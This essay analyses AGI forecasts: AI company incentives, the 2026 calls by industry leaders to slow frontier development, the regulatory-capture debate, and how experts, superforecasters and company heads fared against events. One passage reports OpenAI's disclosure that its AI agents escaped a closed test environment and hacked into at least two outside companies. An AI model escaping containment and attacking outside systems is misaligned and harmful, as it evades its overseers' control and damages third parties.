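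Hiring may also reward people for voicing the right views. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell rival companies which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that the rivals then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Candidates could misstate their opinions about AGI for the same reason.

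This explanation is hard to separate from self-selection, because people choose their friends partly for their beliefs. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026, within weeks of METR's report, and it is equally hard to tell whether they were herding or responding sensibly to the same news.

### When companies ask for a slower pace

In 2026 many people at AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry. This would be strange if they were only trying to sell AI, so it has become the main evidence that their confidence is sincere.

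SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

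The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing down later, not to slow anything down now.

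In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

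Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a general power to pace development. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggested that governments should be able to block training or releases, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

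#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. In September he had told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Sacks wanted ordinary product liability law, rather than a system of government approval, to restrain AI companies. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

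Parts of the plan would help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

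Other parts of Amodei's position don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually want a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz instead quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Anthropic also committed in September to letting in outside evaluators, before any law required it, and had started working with them by November.

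Sacks has a point that a company risks less by asking for a rule than by slowing down alone. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days. A company that waited alone for 90 days could fall behind its rivals by that much, but if every company had to wait, the leader would stay ahead. A leading company might therefore support such a rule whether it feared AI or only wanted to protect its position. The employees make a similar point about competitive pressure in their letter, so refusing to slow down alone doesn't prove that a company is insincere either.

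If the warnings were meant to win favours in Washington, they had not worked well by December. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But the day after Terry's article, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits. The warnings could still have been lobbying that failed, though companies would have had good reason to drop a campaign that was losing them political support.

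#### What the warnings imply about the date

The letter and essays are fairly strong evidence that many people inside AI companies sincerely believe AI could soon become dangerous, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive by a particular year.

The letter gives no date, so somebody who saw only a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 could sensibly sign it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were asked and declined. Google and Meta alone employ well over 100,000 people, though only a small fraction of them build frontier models.

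Sincere people can also share a mistaken belief. If believers are more likely to join AI companies, those companies will have plenty of staff willing to sign such a letter whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The letter weakens the explanation based on money, but not the ones based on self-selection and shared social circles. Amodei's claim that AI had sped up since the summer is better evidence about timing, because METR then checked a version of it and largely agreed.

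### What outsiders have at stake

Outsiders have interests too. The firm Good Judgment, for example, depends on the work of superforecasters. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP forecasts of when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report differed greatly from the summary, and that the best approach was to combine superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment may be right, but its interest in doubting that AI will replace human forecasters is as clear as OpenAI's interest in expecting AGI.

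Professors rarely have such a direct stake, but they can build a reputation on scepticism. They also have a reason to name late dates in public, because an academic who wrongly predicts AGI by 2030 will look gullible, while one who wrongly says "not for decades" will have made the same mistake as many others. This explains their answers to LEAP less well, since the typical answer is still late even though the white paper quotes experts without naming them.

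Outsiders' habit of caution may explain more of the difference. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey justified their growth forecasts with historical averages and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy, but that assumption works badly for a technology that improves several-fold in a year.

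Lack of access affects even well-informed outsiders, and some of them are also behind on public results. In late 2025 the typical LEAP expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A newly released OpenAI model had already reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts. The model solved only five of fifteen problems, so luck may have helped, but the result was public.

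Outsiders can't see inside a company, so they have to decide how much of what it says to believe. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Those who thought it likely most often mentioned a remark by Hassabis in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of them. Their forecasts therefore relied on a company's claim and can't count as independent support for it. Most of those who thought it unlikely ignored the remark, and a few dismissed it. One of them instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Seventeen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

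## Whose forecasts have matched events

Since 2022, AI has passed tests sooner than most people expected. Superforecasters often predicted the latest dates, AI experts came somewhat closer, and company leaders predicted dates that were only a little too early. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the economy by now were also right. This record helps in predicting the next year or two, but it is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the only AGI forecasts settled so far are ones that failed.

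### The old failures

The common claim that experts are no better than amateurs at predicting AGI comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They studied 95 published dates for human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s, and classed 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert. In both groups, more than a third put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had put AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions, and that newer forecasts might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

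The comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong's new comparison shows large differences between groups:

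| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Company heads today expect general AI roughly two decades earlier than outside experts do, which is the pattern self-selection would produce. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that groups selected for optimism give median dates about two decades earlier than others. The data are very sparse, however, and the gap doesn't show which side is wrong.

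The resemblance to past failures is weak evidence too. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to have fairly short waits. Someone who says "in twenty years" every year will also be wrong many times, in the same words, before being right once. Another weakness of the collection is that it reduces each survey to a single prediction, so the 67 computer scientists whom Donald Michie asked in 1972 count for no more than one journalist.

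Armstrong and Sotala's better argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that people become good judges when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about AGI. Forecasters do now get that feedback about narrower abilities, and several groups have enough settled predictions to compare.

### Test scores since 2022

Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on LEAP's panel, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

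The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled. Four of those were about AI's results in competition mathematics, a broad set of exams, a test of reading long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

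| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong, but they too thought each of these results was unlikely. Their advantage may also have come more from optimism about their own field than from insight. The same optimism made experts less accurate on climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

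#### The time horizon

The choice of trend explains a more recent miss. Todd writes that most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. The survey results suggest a slightly smaller miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of LEAP's panel opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's forecast but below the other two.

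But almost eight months of the year remained. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours if β is 1, about twice what the experts and superforecasters expected. Todd's own forecast of six hours was much closer.

Going from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by December requires one doubling every seven months, which was the trend up to 2025. One doubling every 3.6 months would have given 7.5 hours. The experts and superforecasters had in effect extended the older, slower trend, which was the wrong one to use. Superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than experts on this question, so they are not always the group that expects the slowest progress.

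#### FrontierMath and its mistakes

In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best AI actually scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd seems to have greatly underestimated the speed of progress, despite already expecting faster progress than most of the panel.

Part of the jump came from corrections to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. A score of 94% almost certainly refers to the corrected test, since a model normally gets no credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong.

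As a rough adjustment, suppose that a third of the old problems were impossible to get right. A score of 40% on the old test would then mean solving 60% of the sound problems, and Todd's forecast of 32% would be equivalent to 48%. AI would still have done almost twice as well as he predicted, rather than almost three times as well. His forecast of 97% for 2030 would have been impossible to reach on the old test, however good AI became.

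#### A group that got the tests right

People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should have contained it.

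| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
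| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters did well on tests and badly on money and public opinion. Their near-perfect combined median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 immediately passed the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who answered before OpenAI announced it. People who answered afterwards overshot by about ten points.

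### Mathematics

Almost everyone failed to predict the progress in mathematics. In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' ESPAI survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd. He reports that AI solved one in September 2026 and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

LEAP asked its experts about a milestone that was easier to reach, because "substantially assist" was enough. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of reaching it by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 9% by the end of 2026, and a median of 2054 implies about 5%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

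Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so AI solving one famous problem wouldn't prove these forecasters wrong. The hundreds of other open problems it solved in the same few months are stronger evidence against them. Todd can name few people who predicted this. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Picking out one correct forecaster afterwards has the same flaw as publishing the best of twenty attempts, unless somebody also counts Schmidt's other predictions.

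A forecasting question can also stay open after the event most people had in mind has happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Because Alpöge guided Claude to its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that proof may never meet Metaculus' criteria, though it easily meets LEAP's standard.

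In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used this hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, as a warning against confident early dates for AGI. The 2026 proof shows that confident late dates can be wrong for the same reason.

### Revenue and the pace of *AI 2027*

Even bold forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

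Epoch AI examined why the forecasts for 2025 were too low. The survey gave respondents a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times, which hardly anyone predicted. Todd may have overestimated growth when he forecast $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026.

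On most other measures, events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Such figures depend heavily on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their earlier figure of 65% by averaging their results by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

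These percentages are easier to interpret as delays. The scenario came out in April 2025, so an event it places in December 2027 would come 32 months after publication. At 90% of the pace, it would take nearly 36 months and happen in March 2028, and at 70% it would happen in January 2029. A few years ago, forecasters would have considered either date very early. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

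### What cautious forecasters got right

AI has had no large effect on total economic output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Todd also predicted this, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

The cautious forecasters deserve credit for this, but it is only weak evidence for their forecasts over the bold ones. Suppose someone who expects AGI in 2045 was 98% sure of seeing no large effect by 2026, and someone who expects it in 2030 was 90% sure. The absence of a large effect then favours the later date by a ratio of only 1.09. It would count for more against someone who had predicted mass unemployment by now.

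Public concern is a better example of cautious forecasts being right. Some of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem by the end of 2025, because of lost jobs or fear of AI. The actual share was well under 1%. Dwarkesh Patel's view, which Epoch AI quotes with some sympathy, is that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. The revenue figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness, as is a smaller result from Todd. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

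### How much the scorers matter

Two scorers reach opposite verdicts on the same company leaders' forecasts. Todd finds that what the leaders promised within six months happened within six to 18 months, and calls this only slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger has settled three of the leaders' claims and marks all three as missed. Another miss on its list is the prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only forecast it counts as a success is the one about the Olympiad gold medal.

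The Ledger records whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. A prediction that comes true two months late therefore counts as a failure in the Ledger but nearly a success by Todd's measure. The length of the delay is usually more useful for planning, but the missed deadline matters more when judging whether to believe a company's date.

Success rates also mean little unless the forecasters gave probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% success rate would be excellent if the predictions were unlikely to come true, but poor if they were nearly certain to.

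Most of the scorers have a stake in the result. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to feature. He reports that his own were too slow, an admission of error that also supports his case for early AGI. *AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, who also helped with Epoch AI's review. The tournament is the fairest source, because its organisers wrote the questions and recruited both groups before anyone knew the answers.

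### Why the record says less about AGI

#### Four questions or one

Few questions have been settled, and the AI ones mostly depend on how fast language models improve. All four of the tournament's AI questions became easier when the models improved faster than expected. Multiplying the ratios for these questions makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' forecasts if the questions were independent. If the four amount to one question, the ratio is about 2.8.

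Which forecasters look accurate also depends on the period. During a few years of fast progress, the most optimistic group will look the most accurate, whatever its reasons. AI researchers' forecasts looked good over a different period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI round with events up to early 2023, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". Later respondents to the same survey expected progress in mathematics to be far slower than it was.

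#### Tests that companies aim at

Companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a forecaster can predict the scores correctly and still be wrong about AI's general ability. Tests with new problems partly avoid this problem. In October, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems to solve in 24 hours without human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Training on old test questions can't explain this progress in mathematics.

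In the same trial, the open-weight system did much worse than a forecaster relying on benchmark scores would have expected. Epoch AI had measured open-weight models, which anyone can download, as about four months behind the best closed ones. But the system solved none of the ten problems, and the graders found it generally weaker than the leading model from ten months earlier.

#### Short-run skill and long-run dates

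Two studies compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, and neither found a link. In the tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters held similar views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Among the 421 people in Epoch AI's review, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

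Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so another year of rising scores won't settle their disagreement.

Company leaders' accuracy may carry over even less to predicting AGI. They can predict the next six months partly because they have already seen the models they will release, but nobody has seen a model that would count as AGI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a related problem about AI forecasters. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy declines on unusual ones, such as conditional forecasts. When AGI will arrive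 is a highly unusual question.

### Reweighting the groups

For test scores in the next year or two, the most recent trend is a good starting point, and after that, people who follow AI closely deserve more weight than superforecasters in general. Company leaders' predicted dates are also useful here after allowing for a delay. On jobs, output and public opinion, the cautious groups have earned at least as much weight as the bold ones.

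Company leaders' AGI dates are hard to adjust for the delay Todd found because that delay can be read in two ways. In January 2025, Amodei forecast general AI by 2026 or 2027. If leaders' claims come true up to a year late, the end of 2027 becomes the end of 2028 at the latest. If they take up to three times as long as promised, it becomes the end of 2033. The six-month promises Todd examined fit both readings equally well, and they don't rule out that a more difficult promise is never kept.

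For AGI itself, the weight given to each group's forecast should depend on why the group gives that date. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a reader starts with a 25% belief that AGI is coming soon and splits the remaining 75% equally between two reasons for expecting it late.

| View | Belief before | Chance it gave to progress this fast | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 25% | 50% | 36% |
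| AGI late, because AI will improve slowly | 37.5% | 10% | 11% |
| AGI late, because test scores reveal little about AGI | 37.5% | 50% | 54% |

The recent record nearly eliminates the view that AI will improve slowly, but most of the belief in that view shifts to the other reason for expecting AGI late. If "soon" means an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and "late" means 20%, the reader's overall forecast rises only from 35% to 41%. A reader who assumed that everyone with a late date expected slow progress would have gone from 35% to 57.5%.

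Old mistakes also shouldn't count fully against new forecasts. The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress in 2022 have since moved their AGI dates much earlier. Adjusting their current dates to be earlier still because of those errors may correct for the same mistake twice.

A more direct test will come by 2028. The AI Futures Project gives AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before then, while LEAP's experts imply only about 3%. If AGI arrives in that time, the Project will have given that outcome more than ten times the probability the experts did. If it doesn't, the experts will have given that outcome only about twice the probability the Project did, because the Project also sees a fair chance that AGI will take longer.
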